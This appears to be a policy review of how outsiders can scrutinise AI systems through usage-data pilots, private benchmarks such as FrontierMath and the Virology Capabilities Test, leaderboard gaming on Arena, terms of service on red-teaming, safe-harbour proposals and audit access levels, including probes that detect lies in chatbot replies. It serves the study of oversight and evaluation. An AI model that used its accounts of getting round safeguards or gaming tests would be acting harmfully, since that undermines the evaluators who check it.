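The Stanford group had Claude sort 249,834 conversations by how much harm a mistake could do. Work counted as "consequential" if it affected outsiders, was hard to undo or mattered a good deal within an organization, such as a delicate email to a client. "High-stakes" work included regulatory filings and contracts. Consequential tasks made up 44% and high-stakes tasks another 12%. The high-stakes share was highest for legal and financial guidance, at about 24% of conversations.

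Anthropic wrongly summarizes this as over half of Claude conversations. The 56% excludes the 34% of conversations that involved no task with clear stakes, such as casual chat. The share of all conversations is about 37%. Another question in the same study supports this calculation. High-stakes tasks appeared in 7.8% of the whole sample, which is almost exactly 12% of the two thirds with clear stakes. The paper's abstract similarly reports teaching in 67% of conversations, but that is 67% of the 175,000 in which the user was trying to learn something, or 47% of the total.

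Users led and Claude assisted in 72% of conversations, while Claude worked alone or nearly alone in 18.2%. Claude's share of solo or nearly solo work was 58.7% for making presentations and 4.9% for personal medical guidance. People put in more effort as the stakes rose. Conversations averaged 6.5 turns for trivial tasks and 12.4 for high-stakes ones, and the share of users who took Claude's output unchanged fell from 21% to 13%.

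Users reworked Claude's output in 60% of consequential conversations but 52% of high-stakes ones, where they more often just asked for explanations (21%, up from 11%). Shao and colleagues first describe this as people scrutinizing an answer before they rely on it, and later as a possible weakening of oversight where it matters most. The percentages fit both readings, but a regulator would react very differently to each.

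Of the conversations, 49.7% contained friction, meaning a misunderstanding, a wrong answer or another obstacle. Shao and colleagues attribute 38.6% of these cases to the model, 19.4% to the user and the rest to both. False statements by the model account for 8.3% of the cases with friction, or about 4% of all conversations. The actual rate of false statements is probably higher, because the count includes only those Claude detected.

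### Early results from METR and Oxford

METR turned to usage data after running into trouble with its trials, which compared how long developers took with and without AI. In *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) reported that more developers were declining to take part because they did not want to work without AI, which probably makes the measured benefit too small. A study of usage logs doesn't require anyone to work without AI. Claude estimates how long a task would have taken without AI, and METR compares that with the time it took. In an earlier analysis of coding transcripts, METR (2026) divided the estimated time by the actual time, so a task estimated at three hours but finished in one would score three.

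In preliminary results, METR found that newer Claude models save significantly more time than older ones. It also checked Claude's time estimates against known completion times from an earlier study of developers, and the two correlated. The correlation is only limited support, because estimates that were all twice too long would still correlate perfectly. That kind of constant error would cancel out when comparing two models, but only if people gave both models similar work.

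METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a small trial that did not use the pilot's data, reports a result in the same direction. People using Claude Fable 5 to speed up a training script needed about 4.4 hours to match what others achieved in eight hours with the older Claude Opus 4.6.

In the Oxford group's early results, users were more positive when Claude's replies were warm, pushed back when it refused or disagreed, and engaged more intellectually when it was eccentric. The pattern of absorption, frustration and enjoyment resembled the one in a separate study of web browsing. Anthropic gives no numbers for these findings. The tool's design suggests that Claude rated both the user's mood and its own warmth from the same transcript. If so, a friendly reply could have raised both ratings.

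### Why wrong categories were hard to catch

The pilot's most useful lesson for other data-sharing schemes is that a badly worded question still produces a neat set of categories, and a researcher who sees only the categories may not notice that they are wrong.

Anthropic's own researchers refine a question by rewording it many times over several weeks. The outside groups could not do the same, because every new set of results would have needed another privacy review. They used WildChat instead, where they could read the chats and compare them with Claude's answers. Some questions that worked well there produced misleading categories on Claude traffic, which Anthropic attributes to more casual and creative use in WildChat.

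Anthropic describes how such errors arise. If a question requires a judgement about every conversation, Claude will make one even when the chat contains no relevant evidence. Asked about users' attitudes to running, it might decide that someone who wanted book recommendations dislikes exercise. Asked what went wrong, it will find a fault in every conversation unless "nothing" is one of the possible answers. The instructions for naming clusters also favour clear descriptions of harm, so ordinary legal guidance can be labelled "uncredentialed legal advice".

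Reading a few hundred of the conversations would expose most of these mistakes, but the privacy rules kept the outside groups from seeing them, and Anthropic's employees don't see them either when they use the tool for research. The only remaining check was to look for categories that seemed odd, so a wrong category that looked plausible would probably have got through. Anthropic removed one entire Oxford question because it strongly suspected that poor wording had made the descriptions misleading, and its redaction percentages for Oxford exclude that question.

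The Stanford group's checks on WildChat provide little evidence of how accurately the model would label new conversations. For each question, Shao and colleagues labelled ten WildChat conversations by hand and compared their labels with the model's, which matched 56% of the time. They then revised the wording until agreement reached 100% on the same conversations, which shows only that they had fixed the errors they could see. Even on ten new conversations, a question that produces a wrong label one time in ten could quite plausibly get a perfect score.

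For their second test, they ran the questions on 10,000 WildChat conversations and measured how evenly the answers spread across the categories. This identifies questions that put nearly all conversations in one category, but it cannot measure accuracy, since labels assigned at random would also spread evenly.

The pilot's results on stakes and on who led the work therefore deserve more confidence than its results on the causes of friction. The first two come from fixed-choice questions, which Anthropic recommends for measuring how common something is. The causes of friction come from open-ended clusters, which can change from one run to the next on the same data. Anthropic earlier found that about 3% of conversations did not clearly fit their cluster, but it checked only clusters of conversation topics. No published accuracy figure covers questions about Claude's behaviour or users' emotions,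 which make up most of what the Oxford group studies.

Researchers can sometimes check a model's labels against other records instead of reading the conversations. In its own study of Claude Code, Anthropic compared the labels with automatic logs, which showed code changes in more than 90% of the sessions labelled as creating or modifying code, but no such log exists for frustration. Chat histories donated by Claude users, like the ChatGPT histories that Roy Chowdhury and Garimella collected, might be better test data than WildChat, since researchers could read them and they would come from Claude. Anthropic says it is looking for better ways to develop questions in advance.

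### The privacy audit

Anthropic also had outsiders test whether the results could expose anyone. It gave the AI Security and Privacy Lab at Imperial College London the clusters it planned to publish, a list of the harms to guard against, $1,000 in Claude credits and two weeks. The lab could not identify any users, but it linked one cluster to a popular open-source project.

Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) argue in *CLIOPATRA* that the audit does not rule out a type of attack that recovered private details from invented medical chats in their own copy of the tool. Anthropic considers such attacks possible but far too difficult to be worth what they would yield. Annamalai and colleagues want formal guarantees, which mathematically limit what anyone can learn about one person, and say that at least one similar tool already provides them.

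Anthropic plans to strengthen protection by substantially raising the minimum number of users per cluster. This would limit research because rare uses would be the first to disappear from the data, including some that legislators most want to know about, such as conversations about self-harm.

### What outsiders gained and what rests on trust

The pilot is a partial version of the data sharing that Nicholas recommended. Three groups chose their own questions, and Anthropic has published the exact results they received. Other people can recalculate the Stanford percentages, which most company reports do not allow, but they cannot ask a new question or draw a new sample.

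Outsiders also have to take Anthropic's word that it sampled at random, ran the questions as written and removed only what it said it removed. Claude graded its own conversations, which looks like a conflict of interest. Anthropic warns that Claude tends to overstate problems, which suggests that the bias may run against the company. But Anthropic could also use that warning to dismiss an unwelcome finding, and outsiders can't test it without the conversations. An independent auditor who read a small sample under strict confidentiality could measure the errors in both directions, though this would somewhat weaken the promise that no one reads the chats.

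Shao and colleagues' sample limits what policymakers can conclude about work. They write about "the workforce", but their data exclude business accounts and Claude Code sessions and include people asking about their health and lifestyle. They acknowledge that AI agents, which their sample excludes, make up a large and growing share of AI use at work.

Anthropic paid for all the runs and says the pilot's slowness and heavy use of resources are obstacles to expanding it. The speed seems acceptable for studying people's habits, since conversations from April and May led to public results in August, making the data far more recent than WildChat's. The shortage of places is a bigger drawback. Anthropic has invited other researchers to register their interest but has not committed to a number of studies, and a critic without contacts at the company cannot know their chances of getting a place.

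Anthropic believes the pilot was the first time outsiders had run public, independent studies on an AI company's own usage data. The claim depends on the word "independent", because Deming had already studied ChatGPT's logs with OpenAI's economists and Hicke had studied Copilot's as a Microsoft intern. In a separate partnership, Anthropic lets University of Chicago economists work directly with data from its Economic Index. No other large developer appears to let outside groups set the questions and publish without its approval. A lack of technology is probably not the reason, since Annamalai and colleagues list several providers with similar tools for analysing chats.

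Some researchers would prefer not to rely on companies inviting them to study usage data. Guo's *We still don't know how people are really using AI* describes the AI Observatory, a public platform that gathers and analyses real AI conversations outside the companies. Its co-lead Anka Reuel, a doctoral student at Stanford, says no independent source exists to corroborate what the companies publish about their users.

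## Capability benchmarks with private questions

A capability benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. Benchmark developers often keep the questions private to keep the test valid, whereas companies restrict access to usage data mainly to protect their users. When the questions are private, very few people can check the scores, though anyone can quote them.

### Why test makers hide their questions

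Developers train language models largely on text from the internet. If a question and its answer are online, a model may have memorized them, and its score will overstate how well it handles new problems. A developer could also train on the test deliberately. Even without training on it, a developer could still raise its score by trying several versions of a model on the same questions and releasing the one that did best.

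Some questions are also dangerous to publish. A test of whether a model can fix a failing virus experiment needs an answer key, which would help someone attempting the experiment in order to hurt people.

An outsider who sees only the score can't tell whether the answer key is right or whether a test that sounds hard is mostly routine questions. They also can't run the test on a model that the test's owner hasn't tried. Some test makers therefore publish a few sample questions, and others offer to grade answers. Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI models, runs a grading service for CritPt, a test of research-level physics. Researchers submit a model's answers and get back the average accuracy, but not which answers were wrong. Artificial Analysis' *API Access*, a page from early 2026, mentions no approval process. By December, the company was grading only for approved labs and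 researchers, who have to apply from an institutional address. The service is still free, but a capable amateur may no longer be able to use it.

### FrontierMath

FrontierMath is a set of original mathematics problems from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. A typical problem takes a specialist several hours, and the hardest take days. The model submits its answer as a short computer program, so no human has to grade it.

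Epoch AI announced the FrontierMath benchmark in November 2024 without mentioning that OpenAI had paid for it. Epoch disclosed the partnership at about the time OpenAI presented its o3 model that December. o3 scored about 25% on the benchmark, while earlier models had scored about 2%. Epoch did not explain who owned the problems and who could see them until there were further complaints. According to Epoch's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems, owned them, and had access to the problems and solutions, apart from a planned holdout set. Epoch could test any model and publish the result, but it needed OpenAI's written permission to share the problems.

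The contract also explains the late disclosure. Epoch needed OpenAI's permission to name OpenAI as the sponsor. Epoch asked before the November announcement but received permission only shortly before the o3 announcement. Anyone reading about FrontierMath in November would have taken it for an independent test, and nothing in the published material indicated otherwise.

Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems also did not know that an AI company was sponsoring the work. The contract allowed Epoch to tell them, and Epoch accepts that it should have done so more systematically. In the online discussion *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, Epoch's Tamay Besiroglu wrote that the group was "contractually limited" in what it could say but should have insisted on openness with contributors.

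Besiroglu also disclosed that OpenAI's promise not to train on the problems was only verbal. OpenAI has said that it did not use FrontierMath to guide the development of o3, and no public evidence contradicts this. But outsiders could not have detected a breach, and an unwritten promise would be hard to enforce.

The holdout set was meant to deal with this. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*, Besiroglu said Epoch kept a separate set of problems private so that independent testing remained possible. But Epoch clarified that it was still finalizing the set, and *bruce's Shortform* links to a post in which Epoch's Elliot Glazer said it did not exist yet. So nobody could have used it to check o3's score in December.

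Even a finished holdout gives limited protection. OpenAI was to receive the 50 problem statements without the solutions, but a company that employs mathematicians could work out many of them itself. The set is also so small that, for a model scoring around 25%, the scores on these 50 problems and the other 250 can differ by about 13 percentage points by chance alone. The holdout would reveal whether a model had memorized most of the answers, but it could easily miss a modest advantage.

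Epoch AI published a corrected version of FrontierMath in June 2026. *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* reports errors in 42% of the problems. Epoch corrected 135 of the faulty problems and removed 12, leaving 338, of which only 12 are public. OpenAI still has exclusive access to part of the set, and Epoch now states this next to the scores.

The size of that correction is the best available measure of the harm secrecy did here. For about 19 months, officials and journalists could quote scores from a test in which two in five problems contained errors. Not every error would have changed a score, and errors also occur in hard mathematics that is public. But during that time OpenAI could compare its models' answers with most of the solutions, while other mathematicians could see only a handful of sample problems.

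### LMArena and "The Leaderboard Illusion"

Arena, formerly called LMArena, is the website that produced the LMSYS-Chat-1M collection. Visitors vote on which of two unnamed models answered their question better. Because visitors keep bringing new questions, nobody can memorize the whole test in advance. Arena keeps its trials of unreleased models and most of the recent conversations private.

It turns the votes into a ranking with the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method that gives each AI model a score. The gap between two scores predicts how often the higher-scoring AI model will beat the other. On the usual scale, a lead of 100 points corresponds to an expected win rate of about 64%, and a lead of 20 points to about 53%.

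*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) studied two million of these contests, covering 243 models from 42 providers. It found that some companies could enter several unreleased versions of a model under false names, see how each scored and publish only the best. Meta tested 27 versions before releasing Llama 4, or 43 including a separate ranking for image tasks. Google tested ten. The study found no private tests by academic labs.

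Choosing the best of several scores inflates the result because every measured score is partly luck. If a company tests N versions, the highest measured score will on average be higher than the score of any one version picked in advance, even when all N are copies of the same model.

The two sides disagree about how large the effect is. Singh and colleagues simulated it, but their paper gives a gain of about 100 points from ten versions in one place and about 50 points from twenty in another. Arena replied that the simulation used an arbitrary spread of scores. Arena put the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes each, and said the gain shrinks to nothing as new votes come in.

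A small experiment in the paper allows a rough independent estimate. Singh and colleagues entered two identical copies of a model, which scored 1052 and 1069, each with a margin of error of about 20 points. With margins that wide, the best of 27 identical copies would score roughly 20 points too high on average, which is much closer to Arena's figure than to 100. But a small gain can matter in a crowded ranking, and four other models ranked between the two identical copies. Arena replied, correctly, that the two scores agree within their margins of error. Because of those same margins, a company with many tries can expect to move up a few places by luck.

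Arena is probably right that luck of this kind fades with fresh votes and that lasting gains must come from a better model, but that model may only be better at pleasing Arena's voters. When Llama 4 came out, the version near the top of the ranking was not the one people could download. Willison (2025) quotes Arena's statement that Meta should have made clear it had entered a version customized for human preference.

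The second complaint is that model makers receive unequal amounts of data. A company whose model takes part in a contest usually sees the visitor's question, and Singh and colleagues estimated that Google had received 19.2% of all the data and OpenAI 20.4%. By comparison, 83 open-weight models, which anyone can download, had together received 29.7%, and another 41 models whose makers also release the code or training data had received 8.9%. Arena countered that open models accounted for 40.9% of the contests, and accused the paper of leaving out the open-weight ones. The paper did count them, and its two categories of open model add up to 38.6%, close to Arena's figure. Two companies still received about as much data as 124 open models.

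Singh and colleagues tested how useful the data are by increasing their share of a model's training mix. When Arena conversations made up 70% of the mix, the model's win rate on ArenaHard, a fixed test of 500 questions, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, with little benefit on other tasks. Arena pointed out that an AI judge grades ArenaHard, so the result isn't direct evidence about human votes. Singh and colleagues answer that objection only partly, by citing a 98.6% correlation between ArenaHard and the live ranking. That correlation describes models in general and might not hold for one trained to do well on this kind of question.

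Several of the paper's authors work at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, and they disclose this. Arena says its policy on testing unreleased models had been public since March 2024 and was open to everyone. It also says it tested nine such models for Cohere in early 2025, more than for OpenAI or xAI. Still, a policy open to everyone can produce the pattern Singh and colleagues found, without any favouritism, if only some companies know how to use it.

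*The Leaderboard Illusion* reported that Arena had quietly retired 205 of 243 models while officially listing only 47 as retired. Arena has since adopted part of what the paper recommended, and now keeps a public list of retired models. Under Arena's policy as of April 2026, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, a score from private testing is preliminary until enough people have voted on the released model. Companies may still privately test as many versions as Arena's systems can handle, and Arena still reports those results only to them. Arena publishes its ranking software and a fraction of its data, so outsiders can check the method but cannot recalculate the full ranking.

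Constantin (2026), in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses, just became a 100 million dollar business*, reports that Arena's paid evaluations reached $100 million in annualized revenue. In *New Product*, which introduced that service, LMArena promises to treat every model the same. But Arena now earns money from companies it ranks, and it might lose customers if it published all the private scores.

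### The Virology Capabilities Test

The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), from the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio and the Center for AI Safety, has the strongest reason for secrecy. It measures whether a model can work out what has gone wrong in a virology experiment, often from a photograph. SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance* explains that such troubleshooting depends on knowledge people pick up more from lab meetings and hallway conversations than from textbooks. SecureBio drew on 68 experts and kept 322 questions, 221 of them with images.

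Expert virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions from their own specialities, according to *AIs are expert level at many virology skills*. OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8% and beat 94% of the experts it was compared with. TakeOverBench's *Biological weapons development* lists 48% for Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, and SecureBio has since recorded a new high with an unreleased model. The experts' average is low partly because the questions are hard. The scores don't measure the chance that a novice with a chatbot could make a virus, because the test involves no laboratory work.

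The organizations allowed to run the VCT are mostly the companies whose models it tests. TakeOverBench quotes Anthropic's statement that major labs share the test through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. SecureBio also runs it, sometimes on unreleased models. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) shows that a newer developer can get access too, though the company reports results only for the text-only questions. Anyone else needs permission from someone who already has the test.

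Under its published rules, SecureBio keeps some questions from everyone outside the organization and regularly compares models' scores on them with their scores on the rest, since a model that does much better on the shared questions may have seen them before. It also plants unique marker text in its tests to search for leaks. Companies may not train on any part of a test, and when SecureBio runs a private test itself, they receive overall scores but no solutions. It's less clear how that last rule applies to the VCT, because a lab that grades its own model presumably needs the answers.

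The same rules let developers ask SecureBio to remove confidential business information from its public reports, but not unfavourable results. On paper, this gives SecureBio more independence than METR had when it tested GPT-5.1-Codex-Max.

A virologist at a health ministry might reasonably want to know more than a score, such as how many questions concern dangerous viruses or whether other experts would accept the official answers. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk of developing bioweapons?* counts the VCT among the three most common published biology benchmarks. It rates such benchmarks as easier to interpret than companies' other tests because readers can usually study some example questions. However, a few examples can't show whether the whole test is sound. The test also appears to have changed, since Reflection AI gives its full length as 279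 questions. SecureBio may have withdrawn the other 43 or may be holding them back, so readers should be careful about comparing a new score with o3's.

Governments could have a few cleared virologists inspect the questions and publish an opinion on their quality, rather than release the whole test, which would be a bad remedy. The opinion would give other readers some basis for trusting the score without revealing any answers.

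### What people may do with the scores

Benchmarks with private questions can release their scores on very different terms, and Epoch AI's are the most generous. Epoch's *Use this data* (2024) says that anyone may use, distribute and reproduce its data with credit, under a Creative Commons Attribution licence. The licence does not cover the questions, which belong to their creators, or results that Epoch takes from other projects, which keep their original terms. FrontierMath therefore combines freely reusable scores with problems that OpenAI owns.

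METR publishes its time-horizon results but keeps some of the tasks private. Readers can refit the curve, and the fitting choices matter. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) notes that the group has published research on how its assumptions affect the results. METR has also released Hawk, its software for running large evaluations, and at least one government unit uses it. A government could repeat METR's procedure on its own tasks, but this would not show whether METR's private tasks are representative of real work.

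Artificial Analysis sells access to its data. Its *Website Terms of Use* (2024) permit "personal, noncommercial use" and forbid republishing any part of the site without permission. Read literally, they would stop an official from pasting a chart into a briefing. The company's developer documentation still linked to these terms in late 2026.

Artificial Analysis' *The model intelligence API* offers bulk data at three levels of access. The free level is for "internal use only" and requires crediting the company, the paid Pro level allows restricted external use, and full redistribution requires a commercial licence. The free and Pro levels are for organizations with fewer than 150 employees. Most ministries are larger, so they would have to negotiate a price even for internal use. The free allowance has also fallen from 1,000 requests a day in early 2026 to 100.

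These terms have a reasonable purpose. Running every new model through many tests is expensive, and without them a rival could copy the results and sell them. A company funded by fees from data users may also depend less on the developers it ranks, although Artificial Analysis's customers include AI labs.

### Two official claims and their sources

Tracing particular claims back to their data is the easiest way to see how much these terms affect official reports. The 2026 report by Bengio and colleagues came out on 3 February, according to PR Newswire's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026). Two of the report's claims concern programming and virology.

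| Claim | Likely source | Terms | Age of the data on publication | A later result already public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI agents reliably complete software tasks of about half an hour | METR's time horizon for GPT-5, August 2025 | Results public, some tasks private | 6 months | GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025, 3 months newer |
| Leading models outperform experts at virology troubleshooting | VCT score for o3, April 2025 | Scores public, questions restricted | Between 9 and 10 months | Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025, 7 months newer |

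The sources are likely but unconfirmed. The programming figures are closest to METR's results for GPT-5, so that model gives the best estimate of their date. The o3 result is the best-known comparison with experts in virology.

Neither delay seems to have done much harm. METR's 80% time horizons for GPT-5 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max are both about half an hour. In virology, scores of 44% and 48% are both about twice the expert average. Broad claims stay true for longer than precise ones, which is a good reason for official reports to prefer them. The access terms can't explain the delays, because the later scores were also public. The delays more likely came from the time it takes to draft and review a report with more than 100 contributors.

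Governments can avoid outside licences by running their own tests. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* says that models now complete apprentice-level cybersecurity tasks 50% of the time, up from just over 10% in early 2024. Because these figures come from the institute's own evaluations, it needed nobody's permission to publish them. But legislators and other governments have to trust its choice of tasks, much as they would have to trust a company's.

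A simpler explanation is that officials cite results that are well known and easy to state, whatever the licence. "Half an hour" and "better than most experts" fit in a sentence, and both come from tests with restricted questions. Citing a published number does not normally require a dataset licence. Test makers also promote their work. SecureBio's *2025 in Review* describes briefings for senior decision-makers and calls the VCT its flagship effort of the year. NTI's *AIxBio horizon scan winter 2025 2026*, from a policy institute concerned with nuclear and biological threats, relies on the VCT to state that leading models outperform human experts.

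For these two claims, the simpler explanation fits better. But claims that reached an official report are weak evidence about the effects of restrictive terms, because any evidence the terms kept out would not appear there. A fairer test would compare how often officials cite equally well-known benchmarks with different licences. Licences probably matter more when an official wants to do more than quote a number, such as reproduce a chart, combine datasets or check whether a headline score depends on a few unusual questions.

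## Independent testing under the companies' terms of service

Researchers who write their own questions can test a model without a benchmark owner's permission, but they need an account with the company that provides the model. Anyone can open one. Account holders see the released model's answers with its safeguards switched on, and they can pay to send questions automatically through the API, the interface that lets other software query a model. They can't see the model's internal workings, and the company can close their account.

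### What the terms forbid

Davidson, Muir and colleagues (2026), in *Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms*, compared the terms that Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, OpenAI and xAI had in force in November 2025 and found that they varied substantially in strictness. The table below covers only OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. OpenAI's rules come from its *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, and its *Terms of Use* (2026), which govern consumer accounts outside the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* took effect on 12 November 2026, according to the page *Anthropic API Usage Policy* on ConductAtlas, a site that tracks companies' terms. ConductAtlas also quotes Google's general terms on testing. Google's rule on competing models comes from its *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* (2024), and Google kept the rule in a later version.

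| Company | Testing safeguards | Training on outputs | Suspension |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Bans "unsolicited safety testing" and "circumventing our safeguards" | Banned for models meant as "alternatives to or substitutes for" its own | Possible if use "could cause risk or harm to OpenAI, our users, or anyone else" |
| Anthropic | Bans bypassing guardrails "without prior authorization" | Banned for any "AI model" without the same authorization | Possible if it suspects that a user "may have violated" the policy |
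| Google | Bans "adversarial prompting" outside its own testing programmes | Banned for "models that compete with the Services" | Can cover the user's whole Google account |

OpenAI prohibits "unsolicited safety testing" in the same list as weapons development and terrorism, but doesn't define the term. Its rules on training models permit "model evaluation and benchmarking". A researcher who measures how often ChatGPT gives the wrong dose of a medicine could be doing either. OpenAI's consumer terms also forbid extracting output automatically, so a large test has to use the API. The model may behave differently there because it lacks the instructions and filters that OpenAI adds to ChatGPT.

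A researcher whose Google account is suspended may lose their email and documents as well as their project. The phrase "risk or harm to OpenAI" in OpenAI's terms isn't limited to technical harm, so read broadly it could cover an embarrassing finding. OpenAI lets users appeal suspensions.

### What the access programmes grant

Each company can lift some of these limits for people it approves. OpenAI may grant "case-by-case exceptions" after looking at the partner, the proposed use and the safeguards, and each exception covers only that partner and use. Its only example is national security and law enforcement. Members of Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program and Life Sciences Verification Program can get Claude with adjusted safeguards. Google exempts people who take part in its own safety and bug testing.

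These routes suit some kinds of research much better than others. Security specialists and biologists can apply to Anthropic's programmes, but Anthropic names no equivalent for researchers who want to test how its models handle election misinformation or conversations about self-harm. Those researchers would have to ask for authorization individually.

Harrington and Vermeulen (2024) reviewed six developers and interviewed researchers for *External researcher access to closed foundation models*. They found that some companies also subsidize API use for researchers. Free credits help people who can't afford a large test, but they don't by themselves permit a test that the terms forbid. Harrington and Vermeulen also found that developers control admission to their programmes and can favour research that matches their priorities or threatens them less commercially.

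### Why companies restrict testing

A question about a nerve agent looks the same whether it comes from a tester or from someone who wants to use the answer. Google's *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* describes how software and human reviewers look for signs of misuse, including attempts to get around safety protections, but honest testing produces the same signs. If a company exempted everyone who claimed to be doing research, attackers would claim that too.

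Companies also want to stop distillation, in which a developer trains a new model on a stronger model's answers. OpenAI argues that distillation can pass on a model's capabilities without its safeguards. That argument may be sound even though banning distillation also protects OpenAI's revenue. Large tests can look like distillation, because both involve sending thousands of systematic questions and saving the answers.

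Auditors often train a small model to sort or score a larger model's answers, and whether they may do so depends on the wording of each company's ban. OpenAI's ban would probably not cover this, since a sorting tool is not a substitute for ChatGPT. Anthropic's ban covers training any AI model on Claude's outputs. An auditor who reads it literally would need permission first, although Anthropic's examples suggest that the company meant to prevent copying. OpenAI's ban also applies if someone later uses answers from an evaluation to train a competing model. Testers who publish full transcripts so that others can check their work cannot control who trains on them.

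### The safe harbour proposal

*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) proposes that companies make two commitments to people who look for flaws in good faith. Under a legal safe harbour, a company would promise not to sue them for breaking its terms or under American laws on computer intrusion and bypassing copyright protection. Under a technical safe harbour, it would make all reasonable efforts not to penalize their accounts and would reinstate any it had suspended wrongly.

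Longpre et al. base their case for these promises on their own experience and informal discussions with colleagues. They knew that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had suspended accounts during public interest research, but withheld most of the details to protect the researchers. In the case they do describe, Midjourney repeatedly suspended an artist who had found that its image generator had a "visual plagiarism problem". They also write that OpenAI often enforced its rules loosely. Their evidence shows that suspensions happened but not how often, and they acknowledge that they heard only from people who had gone ahead with their research.

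The terms' effect on which research gets done probably matters more to policymakers than the number of account suspensions. According to Longpre and colleagues, researchers had reason to choose safer subjects, such as text rather than images, and some shared sensitive findings only with close contacts. Much of the work used Meta's Llama 2, partly because researchers could download it and test it on their own machines without risking the loss of an account.

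To qualify for protection, a researcher would have to follow published rules, such as reporting a flaw promptly, keeping the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days, and leaving other people's data alone. Anyone could qualify, because protection would depend on conduct, not identity. The company also could not be the only judge of whether a researcher had acted in good faith, a power that Meta and Anthropic reserved for themselves at the time. The companies' promises would not protect researchers from criminal prosecution, and producing certain images is a crime whatever the purpose.

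Judging conduct afterwards works better for lawsuits than for account suspensions, because a court can examine what someone did months later, while a company may have minutes to decide whether to cut off a user who is asking about pathogens. Longpre and colleagues suggest that universities or other trusted bodies approve researchers in advance and take responsibility for any misuse, as the University of Michigan has done for access to Meta's social media data. The company would then know who is a researcher, but access would again depend on a third party's approval. The artist who tested Midjourney, for example, would have needed an institution to vouch for them. Their alternative proposal is an open appeals process, which helps only after a suspension.

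In 2025 Longpre and a partly different group followed this with *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, about what happens after someone finds a flaw. They proposed a standard form for reporting flaws, company programmes that accept reports on much more than conventional security bugs, and shared infrastructure for passing a report to everyone affected. Shared infrastructure matters because a weakness in one company's model often also exists in others, and a tester who tells only one company leaves the rest exposed.

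Companies have adopted only part of the 2024 proposal. OpenAI responded to an early draft by extending its safe harbour, previously limited to security research, to "model vulnerability research" and "academic model safety research". OpenAI doesn't explain in its current usage policy how that protection fits with the ban on unsolicited safety testing. Neither OpenAI's nor Anthropic's usage policy contains a general exemption for good-faith research on the company's models. Both companies mostly expect researchers to ask permission first, whereas Longpre and colleagues wanted to protect those who hadn't.

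### Access levels for the EU Code of Practice

Even evaluators whom a company invites may get little access. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which companies can sign to show how they meet their duties under the AI Act, calls for "appropriate" access for outside evaluators but doesn't specify what that means. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) proposed three levels of access and matched each to a standard that the Code mentions.

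| Level | Access to the model | Information | Time | Standard in the Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box: questions and answers, including versions without safety training or filters | Minimal, such as a list of safeguards and topics in the training data | At least 20 business days | "Best practice" |
| AL2 | Grey-box: also word probabilities and some retraining | Substantial, such as how the company ran its own tests | At least 20 business days | "State of the art" |
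| AL3 | White-box: also full view of the model's internal workings | Comprehensive, such as complete internal test reports | More than 20 business days | "More innovative" |

An ordinary account gives an evaluator much less access than AL1, even though both are black-box. The filters stay on with an ordinary account, so an evaluator often can't tell whether a model refused to help or was unable to. AL1 lets evaluators switch the filters off and read the model's reasoning. Charnock and colleagues consider AL1 the minimum under the Code, but in practice evaluators have had less time than it calls for. For example, outside evaluators had a week or less with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in 2025.

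Companies have reasons to hesitate over granting the higher levels of access. Word probabilities can reveal a model's size and structure. An evaluator who works for several developers may carry knowledge from one to another, and a dishonest one could misuse a version without safeguards. Charnock and colleagues answer that evaluators can work through an API that never releases the model itself, or on the company's premises with temporary accounts, and they judge AL2 clearly feasible. Their answer seems plausible for AL2, since companies have already granted most of its parts at one time or another. The case for AL3 is weaker because, as they note, nobody had yet tried giving outside evaluators white-box access to a closed model. Some of the tools meant to make such access safe are also still too slow or cumbersome.

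The levels are based on public information about what access companies grant, and the Code can be read in other ways. Charnock and colleagues also think that one form of access generally can't replace another, because some hidden flaws are very hard to find from a model's answers alone, however much an evaluator knows about the training data. If they are right, a tester with only an ordinary account can't make up for shallow access by working harder.

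### The experiment by Goyal, Cen and Ho

In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) measured how well an audit works as the auditor gets deeper access to the model, more queries and more computing power. For each combination of access, queries and computing power, they trained a "probe", a small neural network that turns what the auditor can see into a verdict. They repeated each combination 64 times with different random choices.

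| Audit task | Models audited | Access, from least to most | Queries | Size of probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate how differently a model treats two groups | 1,650 small classifiers | Prediction, raw score, three hidden layers | 4 to 100 per estimate | 500 to 200,000 parameters |
| Detect whether a developer swapped in the answer to a different question | 1,500 small classifiers | The same | 1 to 1,400 per model | 500 to 100,000 parameters |
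| Detect whether a chatbot's reply is a lie | Mistral 24B, Gemma 27B, Llama 70B and Qwen 72B | Reply text, word probabilities, six hidden layers | 100 to 3,000 per model | About 1,200 to 30,000 parameters |

A classifier here is a model that answers a yes-or-no question, such as whether to approve a loan. Hidden layers are the stages of calculation between a model's input and output, and parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a network.

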